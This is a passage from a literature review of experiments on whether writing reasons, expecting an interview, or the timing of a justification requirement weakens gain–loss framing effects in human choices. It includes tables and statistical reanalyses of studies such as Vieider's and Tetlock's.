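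| Cancer treatment | 331 | Chose radiation: 27% (survival), 51% (death) | 61% | 20% |
| Fairness of pay | 360 | Average rating on a four-point scale: 2.35 (cut), 2.79 (rise) | 68% | 23% |
| Tax rule for families | 173 | Support for giving the poor more, from −1 to 1: −0.90 (surcharge), 0.45 (benefit) | over 99% | 98% |

The first two problems most closely resemble ordinary risky-choice framing. If giving reasons had eliminated the framing effect in both, LeBoeuf and Shafir would have had only about a 2% chance of missing it in both. If giving reasons had halved the effect, that chance would have been about 44%. Their results therefore make it very unlikely that writing a brief rationale eliminates risky-choice framing effects, but they don't rule out a substantial reduction.

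Only the tax problem had a framing effect large enough for a sample of 173 people to reveal a halving. Giving reasons did not halve it, so explanation does not weaken every kind of framing effect by half. But the tax problem asks for a judgment of fairness and involves no gamble. For the cancer problem, the significant result in the opposite direction makes a large reduction implausible, despite the low figures in the table.

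Combining the problems would have made the test more sensitive. LeBoeuf and Shafir did score each student on how often their answers went the way the frames predicted. The average score was 0.63, where 0.50 would mean the frames had no influence. The scores had almost no correlation with enjoyment of thinking (0.02), but LeBoeuf and Shafir did not report how they compared between students who gave reasons and students who did not.

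### Medical choices and older adults

Later researchers have mostly tested people on medical choices, using a more demanding exercise than a brief rationale. They usually use a 1982 problem about lung cancer, a fuller version of the treatment choice above. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 live for more than a year and 34 for more than five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 live for more than a year and 22 for more than five. The other frame presents the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Surgery is riskier at first but offers better odds later, and people tend to choose it more often when they read about survival.

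Almashat, Ayotte and Edelstein (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three medical problems and had some of them list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Woodhead summarises what seems to be an earlier report of the same experiment, from 2004. Students who made no list showed a framing effect on only one of the three problems, and those who made a list showed no significant effect on that problem. Each of the four groups had only about 25 students, far too few to establish that the framing effect differed between those who made a list and those who didn't.

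Woodhead repeated the exercise with 63 young adults and 61 people aged 65 to 98. Before choosing, half wrote down the advantages and disadvantages of surgery and radiation and the information that mattered most to their choice. The others first answered questions about stress, dental care and fitness, and explained their choices only after making them. Each person judged three versions of the lung cancer problem, either all in the survival frame or all in the death frame. One version gave running totals of survivors or deaths, as above, one gave the numbers for each period separately, and one gave average life expectancy. The table shows the percentage of people who chose surgery in the survival frame minus the percentage who chose it in the death frame.

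| | Running totals | Separate periods | Life expectancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no list | 38 | 38 | 6 | 27 |
| Younger, list | 22 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Older, no list | −1 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Older, list | 45 | 40 | 17 | 34 |

Woodhead concluded that the lists had protected the younger adults, because their framing effects were significant without a list but not with one. The lists seemed either not to help the older adults or to make their framing effects larger. The groups were too small to support either conclusion. With 13 to 16 people in each frame, the margin of error on a difference between two framing effects is nearly 50 points. Averaged over both ages, the framing effect was about 25 points without lists and 26 with them.

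The second study in *Decisional strategy determines whether frame influences treatment preferences for medical decisions* (Woodhead, Lynch and Edelstein, 2011) appears to use the same participants, since their numbers and ages match. In an analysis of both age groups, the paper reports that making the lists changed neither people's choices nor the influence of the frame. This is the better reading of the data, although a sample this small could have hidden a large effect in either direction.

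Kim and colleagues found that the framing effect shrank when older people had to give a rationale before choosing, as cited in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults* (Thomas and Millar, 2011). Kim and colleagues also used the lung cancer problem, so the choice of problem does not explain why Woodhead and colleagues found no such benefit. Older people may benefit more from the instruction if they otherwise rely more on quick impressions, but Woodhead and colleagues describe the age difference in Kim's data as only marginal.

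Thomas and Millar tried to get people to calculate rather than give reasons. In their first experiment, 120 older and 120 younger adults chose between guaranteed sums and gambles with the same expected value. Between sets of choices, some worked out products such as 20% of $200, and the others recalled the starting amounts from earlier choices. The framing effect was smaller among those who calculated. In a second experiment, with 136 older and 136 younger adults, the effect was smaller among those told to "think like a scientist" than among those told to follow their gut reactions. The second experiment had no neutral group, so the gut instruction may have enlarged the effect. Everyone in these experiments also saw both gain and loss frames, which gave them more chances to notice the pattern.

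Even so, the calculation result suggests that a plain request for reasons may lack a useful step, because people can explain a choice without calculating anything. Those who multiply the chances by the amounts find that the two options are worth the same on average, however the problem describes them.

### What people write

If people take their reasons from the frame, their explanations should use its vocabulary. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, tested this with a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatened 600 students at Columbia University. The certain programme was described as protecting 200 of them in the gain frame and as leaving 400 infected in the loss frame. Fifty-four people, recruited from clubs and workplaces in and around New York, chose a programme alone and then wrote down their reasons.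 Two raters who did not know which frame each person had seen sorted these reasons by content.

People mentioned helping or saving an average of 1.13 times in the gain frame and 0.57 times in the loss frame. They mentioned illness or death an average of 0.25 times in the gain frame and 0.80 times in the loss frame. Half chose the gamble in the gain frame and 80% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 30 percentage points. Everyone gave reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether writing them changed the effect. But people who read about protection mostly wrote about protection, and few considered those who would fall ill.

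The same people then met in groups of three to discuss the problem, agree on a programme and write down their joint reasons. Mentions of helping or saving were now almost equal in the two frames (0.63 and 0.60), but 50% of the groups in the gain frame and 80% of those in the loss frame still chose the gamble. With only 18 groups, this is at most a hint that choices can differ between frames even when the written reasons use similar language. If this holds up, checking a written explanation for one-sided language would not reliably show whether the frame had influenced the choice.

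Milch and colleagues found that the content of the reasons predicted choices better than the frame did. Of 34 groups, including a further 16 that first saw the problem together, 12 mentioned the certainty of an outcome in their written reasons, and nine of those chose the certain programme. Of the 22 groups that did not mention certainty, 20 chose the gamble. But the groups wrote their reasons after choosing, and a group that has settled on the certain programme will naturally praise its certainty, so the reasons may describe the choice more than they explain it.

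In a thesis, Woodhead tested whether people who gave more relevant reasons were less susceptible to framing. Participants earned a mark for each point in their lists that matched a fact in the problem, but their totals did not predict who was susceptible. This was a poor test because people counted as susceptible if they switched treatments between three versions of the problem that all used the same frame. Someone might have switched only because they found life expectancy more persuasive than a table of survivors.

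The 2011 paper has a better test. Woodhead and colleagues sorted people by the kind of reason they gave for their choice. Some relied on the figures in the problem, and others on their own experience or beliefs. One person who chose radiation explained, "Because my mother had surgery and it spread more." In the second study, in which each person saw one frame, 59% of those who gave a reason relied on the figures. Of these, 62.9% chose surgery when they read about survival and 29.0% when they read about deaths, a framing effect of 34 points. Among those who relied on experience, 57.1% chose surgery in both frames.

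In the first study, 80 people thought aloud before each choice and saw both frames at different times. When they based a choice on the figures, they picked surgery 67.3% of the time in the survival frame and 27.4% in the death frame. When they based it on experience, the frame had no significant effect. People gave these reasons before choosing, so they cannot have made them up afterwards to fit the choice. But nobody assigned them which kind of reason to use, so other differences between them may have contributed. For example, the older adults relied on experience more often.

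The reasons based on figures also show that a frame can affect even careful explanations. People in the death frame focused more on the short term, in which surgery kills 10 patients in 100 during treatment and radiation kills none. People in the survival frame gave more weight to the long term, in which surgery leaves more patients alive after five years. Both points are correct and relevant, and a supervisor would probably have found either explanation sound, but the frame influenced which one people used. The theory of reason-based choice predicts this, although these studies do not show that having to state a reason made the framing effect larger.

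Participants who relied on experience were not swayed by the framing, but mostly because they gave the figures little weight. In the first study, 30% of the older adults' responses did not mention the survival or death rates. Someone who chooses a cancer treatment this way avoids the effect of the wording but also makes little use of the evidence.

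## Experiments in which people expect to face an audience

Telling people before they choose that they will have to defend their decision to someone is a stronger test than asking for written reasons. Few such experiments concern framing, and the two most relevant seem to conflict. In one, people who expected an interview chose more consistently across frames, but in the other, accountability made the framing effect larger.

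### An interview in another room

Vieider (2008) reports the more encouraging result in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*. Vieider suspected that economists had been mistaking effects of accountability for effects of money. When economists compare hypothetical choices with choices for real money, the people playing for money often also lose their anonymity, because somebody has to play out the gamble and pay them. Any difference in their choices could come from the money or from the audience. Vieider varied the two separately among 166 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who each received €15 for taking part.

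Of these students, 85 learned that nobody could trace their answers to them, and they dropped their questionnaires into a box by the exit. The other 81 learned that they would take their questionnaires to another room, where an experimenter would interview them about their choices. About half of each group also had a one-in-five chance of playing out one of their choices for real money. To keep winners anonymous, Vieider identified them by random four-digit numbers, and they collected their winnings in sealed envelopes from a secretary on another floor. The students who expected an interview took it seriously, spending almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire than the others.

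One page of the questionnaire contained the same choice in two frames.

| | Gift received first | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | €20 | Receive €5 | 25% chance of winning €20, 75% chance of winning nothing |
| Loss frame | €40 | Give up €15 | 75% chance of losing €20, 25% chance of losing nothing |

With the gift included, both frames offer a choice between €25 for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of €40 and a 75% chance of €20. Vieider printed both frames on one page to encourage people to compare them.

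Among the students who did not expect an interview, 46 of 85 (54%) took the certain option in one frame and the gamble in the other. Among those who expected one, 31 of 81 (38%) reversed their preference in this way. The difference of 16 percentage points is only just statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Vieider also compared the groups separately for imaginary and real payment, and describes both differences as marginally significant. But those comparisons were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a change in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.13 and 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Vieider (2011), the journal version under the same title, also concludes that accountability reduces preference reversals.

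The same students answered six questions that had a correct answer. In one, they could try to win €20 either by drawing one red chip from a bag in which half the chips were red, or by drawing seven in a row, replacing the chip each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. The first bag is the better choice because the chance of drawing seven reds in a row from the second is about 48%, but many people prefer the second because 90% sounds high. With imaginary payment, students who did not expect an interview chose the worse bag 3.4 times out of six on average, and those who expected one chose it 2.5 times. With real payment, the averages were 4.1 and 2.9. Seventeen students who expected an interview chose the better bag every time, compared with two who did not.

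Accountability therefore had a clearer effect on these questions than on framing. This fits Simonson and Nye's theory, because a student preparing for an interview can work out which bag is better by multiplying the chances.

### Fewer reversals need not mean less framing

Vieider takes the fall in reversals as evidence that accountability makes people strive for coherence and so reduces framing effects. But people can reverse their preference in two ways. A typical reversal follows the frame, with the certain option chosen for gains and the gamble for losses. An opposite reversal is the gamble for gains and the certain option for losses. Vieider gives both counts, which makes it possible to calculate the framing effect as well:

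framing effect = (typical reversals − opposite reversals) ÷ number of people

This equals the share of people who gamble in the loss frame minus the share who gamble in the gain frame. People who choose the same option twice add equally to both shares, so they do not affect the difference.

| | People | Typical reversals | Opposite reversals | All reversals | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
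| Imaginary payment, no interview | 43 | 18 | 6 | 56% | 28 points |
| Imaginary payment, interview | 43 | 14 | 3 | 40% | 26 points |
| Real payment, no interview | 42 | 15 | 7 | 52% | 19 points |
| Real payment, interview | 38 | 6 | 8 | 37% | −5 points |

When payment was hypothetical, the students who expected an interview reversed their preference much less often, but the framing effect hardly changed. They made four fewer reversals in the typical direction and three fewer in the opposite direction, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

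Expecting an interview can reduce reversals without reducing the framing effect if many reversals are due to indecision. People who have no preference and answer at random, whatever the wording, will reverse half the time, equally often in each direction. If the prospect of an interview makes them settle on one answer and repeat it, they reverse less often. The framing effect stays the same because their reversals in the two directions were already cancelling out. Their greater consistency may still be useful in itself.

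With real payment, the framing effect fell from 19 points to −5 with accountability, meaning that slightly more of the accountable students gambled in the gain frame than in the loss frame. This drop of 24 points has a margin of error of about 29, so the data do not establish that the interview reduced the framing effect when money was at stake. The accountable group had only 38 people, and if one of the eight opposite reversals had gone the other way, its framing effect would have been exactly zero. With imaginary payment, the drop was 2 points, with a margin of about 27, so the data also do not establish that accountability worked better with real money.

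With the payment conditions combined, the framing effect is 24 points without an interview and 11 points with one. The difference of about 12 points has a margin of error of 20 points, so accountability might have removed the whole effect or made it somewhat larger. If accountability halves a 24-point effect, an experiment like this one has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change. The experiment would need roughly 930 people to have an 80% chance.

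Vieider's statement that accountability reduced both kinds of reversal also needs some qualification. Opposite reversals fell only from 13 of 85 people to 11 of 81, and with real payment they rose from 7 of 42 to 8 of 38. Most of the overall reduction came from typical reversals, which is more favourable to the idea that accountability weakens framing. This result rests on far fewer reversals than the main comparison, but the uncertainty given above already accounts for that.

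Calculating the framing effect also changes the conclusion about money. Vieider reports that real payment did not affect reversals, which were almost as common with it (45%) as without it (48%). But the framing effect was 8 points with real payment and 27 points without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Vieider's separate analysis of each frame also suggests that payment reduced the framing effect, because it made people much less willing to gamble in the loss frame and had no detectable effect in the gain frame. In this experiment, money may have reduced the framing effect at least as much as accountability did, without making people more consistent.

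None of these figures cleanly measures how accountability affects someone who sees only one frame. A student whose first answer followed the wording may have repeated it to be consistent, and both the count of reversals and the calculated framing effect would then miss the frame's influence. LeBoeuf and Shafir avoided this problem by also analysing each person's answer to the first frame they saw, but this was not possible for Vieider's students, who saw both frames at once.

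The distinction between consistency and framing may also help explain Takemura's 1993 experiment on justification. Vieider describes it as another experiment in which each person saw both frames, and says accountability made choices more consistent by about as much as in Rotterdam. If so, justification reduced reversals in Takemura's experiment too, but a framing effect of 27 points remained.

### How careful thought could strengthen a frame

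Igou and Bless (2007), in *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, reached the opposite conclusion from Vieider. They argue that effort can enlarge a framing effect because people often have to add something to a problem before they can decide. This kind of thinking, which they call substantive processing, requires a problem that leaves something open and enough time and motivation to work on it.

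The disease problem gives no information about who the 600 people are, how the programmes work or how certain the scientists' estimates are. In its usual form, it also leaves readers to work out what happens to the people the certain option doesn't mention. A reader in a hurry may compare a few numbers and choose, but a reader who expects to defend the choice may try to imagine the consequences, and the description influences what comes to mind. "200 people will be saved" may bring to mind families who keep a parent or child, which makes it harder to risk those lives, while "400 people will die" may bring to mind funerals, which makes it harder to accept those deaths. On this account, the reader who expects to defend the choice thinks more about the problem but bases those thoughts on how it is framed.

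Igou and Bless tested the idea in three studies, and in all three the frame had more influence when conditions favoured substantive processing. In the first, they used the time people took to decide as a measure of how much they had thought. In the second, they made some people accountable to increase their motivation. In the third, they gave people either 35 or 95 seconds to answer, and the framing effect was smaller among those with less time.

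The first study cannot establish cause by itself, since people who take longer may differ from quick deciders in other ways. They may also take longer because they find the choice upsetting or the options equally good. The other two studies address this problem by changing motivation and time directly. Their agreement makes the theory more convincing than the accountability result alone would, although extra time lets people think without making them answerable to anyone.

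In the first study, Igou and Bless also tested when thinking harder should stop enlarging the framing effect. When they added contextual cues that reduced the need for constructive thinking, greater effort no longer enlarged the effect. If thinking harder simply made people pay more attention to every word, it should have enlarged the effect with or without the cues. The result fits the narrower claim that people use the frame to fill gaps when they have nothing better to use.

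This theory differs from the explanation of the dilution effect, in which accountable people read too much into useless facts. In a framing experiment, people may have to supply the missing facts themselves.

Vieider instead draws on theories that divide thinking into a fast, emotional system and a slower, rule-based one, and argues that accountability weakens framing by mainly engaging the slower system. Vieider cites experiments in which people with an analytic thinking style were less affected by frames, and brain imaging that found more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when choices followed the frame. The imaging shows which activity accompanies a choice, but does not establish that an interview would change it. If slower thinking always weakened framing, accountability and extra time should also have reduced the effect for Igou and Bless, but they did not.

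Time pressure does not always change framing effects in the same direction. Svenson and Benson found in 1993 that a 40-second limit reduced them, much as the 35-second limit did for Igou and Bless. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich found in 2017 that time pressure increased them. The length of the limit may explain the difference. Someone with about one second can do little more than react to the wording, while someone with half a minute can do the arithmetic but may not have time to imagine the consequences in detail. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

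### Having to justify choices that affect someone else

An audience may matter more when the decision affects another person. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, had people make risky choices that determined both their own payment and a passive recipient's. Some had to justify their choices. This requirement significantly reduced loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, but did not change choices between options with only gains or only losses.

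Loss aversion is different from a framing effect, so evidence about loss aversion does not by itself show that justification protects against gain and loss frames. A framing effect requires two descriptions of the same options, while researchers can measure loss aversion with a single description of a gamble that could lead to either a gain or a loss. *Four Essays on Risk, Incentives, and Markets* (Pahlke, 2011) describes an experiment in which students in Munich chose between receiving nothing for certain and an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, from €2 to €10. The gamble is worth nothing on average, so someone who weighs losses and gains equally and cares only about the average should be indifferent.

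Suppose that losing €10 feels twice as bad as winning €10 feels good. If the win is worth 1 unit, a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing €10 is worth half of 1 minus half of 2, or −0.5, so the person turns it down. If having to justify the decision made the person weigh losses and gains equally, the gamble would be worth zero. But this change would not affect choices in a loss frame, because there the extra weight on losses applies equally to both options.

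Pahlke and colleagues also found that justification changed neither choices among gains nor choices among losses. They treat this finding as secondary, but it is the more useful one here. Given this result, prospect theory provides no reason to expect justification to change the framing effect. The test is still indirect, because winning money and losing money are different outcomes, whereas the two frames of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

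Responsibility for another person can change choices even when nobody asks for a justification. In *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2015), people who also decided for someone else were more cautious about even-chance gambles for gains and slightly more willing to gamble over losses. If the same happened in a framing experiment, choices in the two frames would differ more. In a large experiment with a random sample of Danes (*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*), people were less loss-averse when choosing for others than for themselves. But responsibility cannot explain the effect of the justification requirement in the 2012 experiment, because everyone there made choices that affected another person.

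A failed replication gives a stronger reason to doubt the finding in Vieider (2009), *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, that accountability reduces loss aversion. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, set out to learn whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. Neither had any effect in two experiments, so they ran a third that closely followed Vieider's materials and procedures with almost twice as many people. Again they found no reduction, and a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, gave substantial evidence that accountability made no difference.

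Rollwage and colleagues did not repeat the 2012 experiment, in which the choices also affected someone else, so justification might still matter in that situation. But the failed replications make the 2012 result less likely to be reliable. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, a meta-analysis of choices that affect other people, found too few studies to estimate the effect of accountability. The replications do not directly test Vieider's finding on preference reversals, which involves a different task. That finding, however, rests on one modest sample and a result close to the threshold of significance.

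### Explaining the disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict between Vieider's results and those of Igou and Bless comes from treating consistency and framing as the same thing. Vieider's clearest result, that accountable people reversed their preferences less often, is compatible with Igou and Bless's finding that accountability increased the influence of the frame. In Vieider's groups with imaginary payment, accountability barely changed the framing effect, and the margin of error allows for an increase of as much as 25 points.

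The most likely reason for Vieider's result is that the students saw both frames. A student who sees both might expect to be asked "Why did you gamble here but not there?" and decide to give the same answer twice, whereas someone who sees only one frame cannot expect that question. An experiment could test this by announcing an interview to everyone in the same way, then showing half of them one frame and the other half both.

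The problems also differ in how much they leave people to infer. Vieider's money problem describes the certain option completely and states every amount and probability, so Igou and Bless's theory gives little reason to expect accountability to enlarge its framing effect. The theory does predict that accountability will enlarge the effect in the standard disease problem, where the description of the certain option is incomplete. Sieck and Yates's experiment is some evidence against that prediction, because writing about the disease problem at length seemed to weaken its framing effect. But writing an argument for oneself may direct attention differently from preparing for an audience.

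Real money may matter because it makes people calculate. In Vieider's experiment, the framing effect was smallest when students had money at stake and also expected an interview, but the groups were too small to show that the combination was responsible. The subject of the decision may matter too. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* describes two studies in which people who were more involved in a decision showed a larger framing effect when the choice was an emotional one about human lives, but a smaller one in choices that the paper classes as rational. Involvement is not the same as accountability, but the result is a reason not to assume that an interview about €20 would have the same effect as one about 600 deaths.

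The experiments also differ in their audience. People who expect an experimenter to ask about every answer have a reason to check their calculations. More general accountability may change how much risk people find acceptable. When Sheffer and Loewen reminded local politicians of their accountability to voters, some became more willing to gamble. If risk tolerance changes equally in both frames, the framing effect stays the same even though accountability has changed people's decisions.

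Chance could well explain these results, especially any apparent interaction between accountability and money or the wording of a problem. A better experiment would give each person one frame of the disease problem, with either the standard description or a complete one, and tell half of the people in each condition to expect an interview. If accountability leads people to fill gaps in the description with material from the frame, it should enlarge the framing effect mainly with the standard description. If it makes them self-critical enough to work out the missing half, it should shrink the effect with the standard description and make less difference with the complete one. For the standard description alone, the experiment would need almost 13 times as many people as Vieider tested to detect a halving of a typical framing effect.

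## Experiments on when people learn that they must answer for a decision

Vieider's students knew about the interview before they filled in the questionnaire, so they could prepare for it while deciding. Psychologists who study accountability think this timing matters a great deal. They argue that people who know from the start that they must answer to someone look for objections while they can still change their minds, whereas people who find out after committing themselves look for arguments that support their choice. If this applies to framing, having to justify a decision might weaken the framing effect when people learn of it early and entrench it when they learn of it late.

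A person can learn of the requirement before reading the options, after reading them but before choosing, or after choosing. Researchers often call any notice before the choice "pre-decisional", but someone who has read the options may already be leaning towards one of them.

### Before or after seeing the evidence

Tetlock compared early and late notice in a 1983 experiment that used evidence from a murder trial. Accountability eliminated the primacy effect, the extra weight people give to what they read first, and Tetlock and Boettger add that it helped people remember the evidence. But in a review chapter, *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice* (1985), Tetlock reports that accountable people relied less on their existing theory of the case only if they were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. This makes sense,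 because a first impression affects how people read everything that follows, and those who were told late had already finished reading.

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 questions from a personality test, then asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16, which could be checked. One group believed that their predictions were anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions. A third learned this after seeing those answers but before making any predictions, when they could still have reconsidered. The second group described the test-takers in more complex terms, predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence than either of the other groups.

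This is the best evidence that telling people they must justify their choice can come too late if they have already read the problem, even if they have not yet chosen. The timing may matter less for the disease problem, which takes about half a minute to read and usually stays on the page. Someone told at that point can reread the options and work out what happens to the other 400 people. But prospect theory implies that the reader has adopted a reference point by then, and rereading the same words may only confirm it.

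Early notice also reduced the attribution error in Tetlock's 1985 experiment. People make this error when they take an essay as its author's real opinion even though the author was assigned the position. Tetlock and colleagues explain that accountability reduced the error by making people more sensitive to the pressures on the writer.

Later experiments suggest that even early notice has limits. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, told some students at the start that a research director would interview them about their answers and record the conversation. In the first experiment, 80 students learned only that someone had been made to write an essay against euthanasia or the closing of coal mines. Without seeing the essay, they rated the writer's real attitude from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour). Some read an introduction that made the topic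 seem relevant to the kind of person the writer was, for example by linking euthanasia to personality. Among these students, those who expected no interview gave an average rating of about 3.5, and those who expected one gave about 5.5, much closer to the neutral midpoint of 7.

When Corneille and colleagues gave students an essay in later experiments, accountability alone no longer eliminated the error. They argue that accountable people hold back from judging when they can see that they have little evidence, but that strong-looking evidence may help them support the judgment they already favour. Readers of the disease problem are more like the students who had an essay, because either frame gives them what looks like a good reason to choose an option.

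### Before or after taking a stand

Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 experiment on political opinions provides the clearest evidence of bolstering. It tests the effect of commitment rather than late notice, because all the accountable participants expected a discussion from the start. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policy, and the other half rated it first. The researchers promised to keep the written thoughts confidential and show the discussion partner only the ratings.

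Two raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required connecting the considerations, such as by supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes and when guilt was beyond doubt. The table also gives the average political position, on a scale where 7 is the most liberal.

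| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Position, thoughts first | Position, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting a partner with unknown views made people's thoughts about half a point more complex if they wrote them down before taking a stand, and a quarter of a point less complex if they wrote them down afterwards. Anonymous participants' thoughts were no simpler after taking a stand than before, so neither commitment alone nor the order of the tasks explains the change. People's thinking became simpler when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it.

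These changes are small and at the low end of the scale. Even the highest-scoring group averaged 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. If readers of the disease problem responded to the same extent, some would think of the people their frame leaves out, but many would not. The political issues had no correct answers, so the experiment shows that people thought differently but does not show that they judged better.

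Tetlock told Beck in the 2017 interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that bolstering makes people "more extreme and more rigid". The 1989 results support the claim about rigidity. They cannot show whether people's positions became more extreme, because the participants who took a stand first did not rate the policies again after writing.

People who knew their partner's politics moved towards those views, but only when they wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, so that the order would not matter. They concluded instead that participants had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had adopted part of that view. In one of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, people who knew their audience's views also shifted towards them, but did not think in more complex ways. More complex thinking did appear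 among people who did not know their audience's views, and their opinions did not shift.

An audience whose views are known may also get people to consider the other side, if they expect it to disagree with them. Most of the 1989 participants leaned liberal, and overall they wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Yet those who expected a conservative partner and wrote their thoughts before rating the policies gave as balanced a set of arguments as those who knew nothing about their partner. With framing, a reader of the gain frame who expects questions from someone worried about deaths might think of the 400 people who die. The same expectation could also push the reader towards whatever option that person seems to prefer.

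Research on legal judgment has found a similar difference between giving reasons before and after a decision. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures, describes an experiment in which mock judges who gave reasons before their judgment were much less influenced by emotion than those who gave none. Giving reasons afterwards did not reduce this influence. Most countries that require reasons for a verdict nevertheless ask for them after the court has decided.

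People can also become committed to an option before they announce a choice. In a study of auditors and salespeople described in INFORMS's *ACCOUNTABILITY KEEPS DECISIONS MORE HONEST –SOMETIMES– SAYS STUDY OF TWO PROFESSIONS* (2000), Russo, Meloy and a colleague found that professionals who were still deciding distorted new information to favour whichever option they were leaning towards. Accountability reduced this distortion only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. Someone who already prefers one option after reading a framed problem may therefore respond to a demand for reasons much as they would after choosing.

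### Defending a choice that went badly

Bolstering would do more damage if it also led people to put more money or effort into a bad decision, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw found that people committed more to a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for it. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Fox and Staw found in 1979 that decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

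Later attempts to repeat Staw's original result have had limited success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry on Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one other attempt, published by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, and classes its result as mixed. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

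The evidence that accountability itself increases escalation has also weakened. In the 1992 study that Tetlock and Mellers cite, Simonson and Staw found that outcome accountability tended to increase escalation, while process accountability reduced it. Researchers later followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found neither effect. They found neither again in a second attempt with stronger accountability and a larger sample.

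People may well defend decisions that have gone badly, but these experiments don't establish how often an audience leads them to put more money into a failing choice. Such escalation also depends on news that the first choice has failed, which the disease problem doesn't include. The 1989 experiment is more relevant to framing because its participants became defensive without any bad news.

### Early notice without any benefit

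*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) provides the best recent reason to doubt that early notice is enough. The paper examines people's tendency to think better of wrongdoers whose actions benefit them. In one experiment, 967 Americans typed tongue twisters against the clock and were told that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant, who did not exist. A fictitious "decider" then took 25p from one of the two and 75p from the other. Some participants lost the larger sum, which was fair, while others lost the smaller sum, which was unfair but benefited them.

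The accountable participants knew from the outset that the researchers would ask for their impressions of the others. After these participants saw the penalties, the researchers reminded them that they would have to justify their judgments, which they later did in writing. The researchers told the control group that their answers were anonymous and confidential. Participants rated the decider's moral character on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.33 when an unfair decision benefited them and 4.13 when a fair one cost them money. Accountability did not significantly change this gap.

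This result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because the bias was so small. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 0.4 points, twice the average gap, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial reduction.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Lu and colleagues asked 644 people to judge characters who cheated in an exam, took bribes or copied software illegally. In some versions of the stories, the wrongdoing served the reader's own interests. Before judging, the accountable group learned that an experimenter would interview them and record the audio. Readers who stood to benefit gave the wrongdoers an average rating of 3.10, compared with 2.73 from those who did not. Accountability changed this gap by only about 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. This estimate is precise enough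 to rule out that accountability removed the bias completely, but not that it halved the bias. In a further experiment with 641 people, neither process nor outcome accountability made a detectable difference.

Lu and colleagues suspect that online participants still felt anonymous, and their own check gives this some support. In the experiment with 644 people, those who had heard about the interview rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 5.50 out of 7, but the control group already rated theirs at 4.61. The groups therefore differed less than one would expect from the instructions. An earlier experiment that they cite did find that expecting an interview eliminated a related bias, the tendency to see people we like as more moral.

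Another possible reason is that people did not know what was influencing them. Someone unaware that their own gain has affected their judgment can sincerely defend that judgment on other grounds. In their first study, Lu and colleagues explained the bias to half of the 688 participants and asked them to judge by norms such as fairness instead. The bias disappeared in this group, but a similar explanation did not remove it in the last experiment. People who read only one frame may likewise not realise that the wording has influenced them.

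None of these experiments included a group that learned of the requirement only after making a judgment. They show that early notice can fail, but not whether it works better than late notice.

### Timing and gain or loss frames

In most of the framing experiments described earlier, people gave their reasons, or knew that they would have to, before they chose.

| Experiment | When people knew of the requirement or gave reasons |
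|---|---|
| Miller and Fagley | Gave a rationale before making a final choice |
| Sieck and Yates | One group wrote before choosing, and another chose knowing that it would write afterwards |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir | Gave a rationale with each answer, so they could expect the request from the second problem on |
| Almashat and colleagues | Listed advantages and disadvantages before choosing |
| Kim and colleagues | Gave a rationale before choosing |
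| Woodhead | One group made lists before choosing, and the other explained its choices afterwards |
| Milch and colleagues | Everyone wrote down reasons after choosing |
| Vieider | Knew of the interview before answering |
| Igou and Bless | Knew that they were accountable before choosing |

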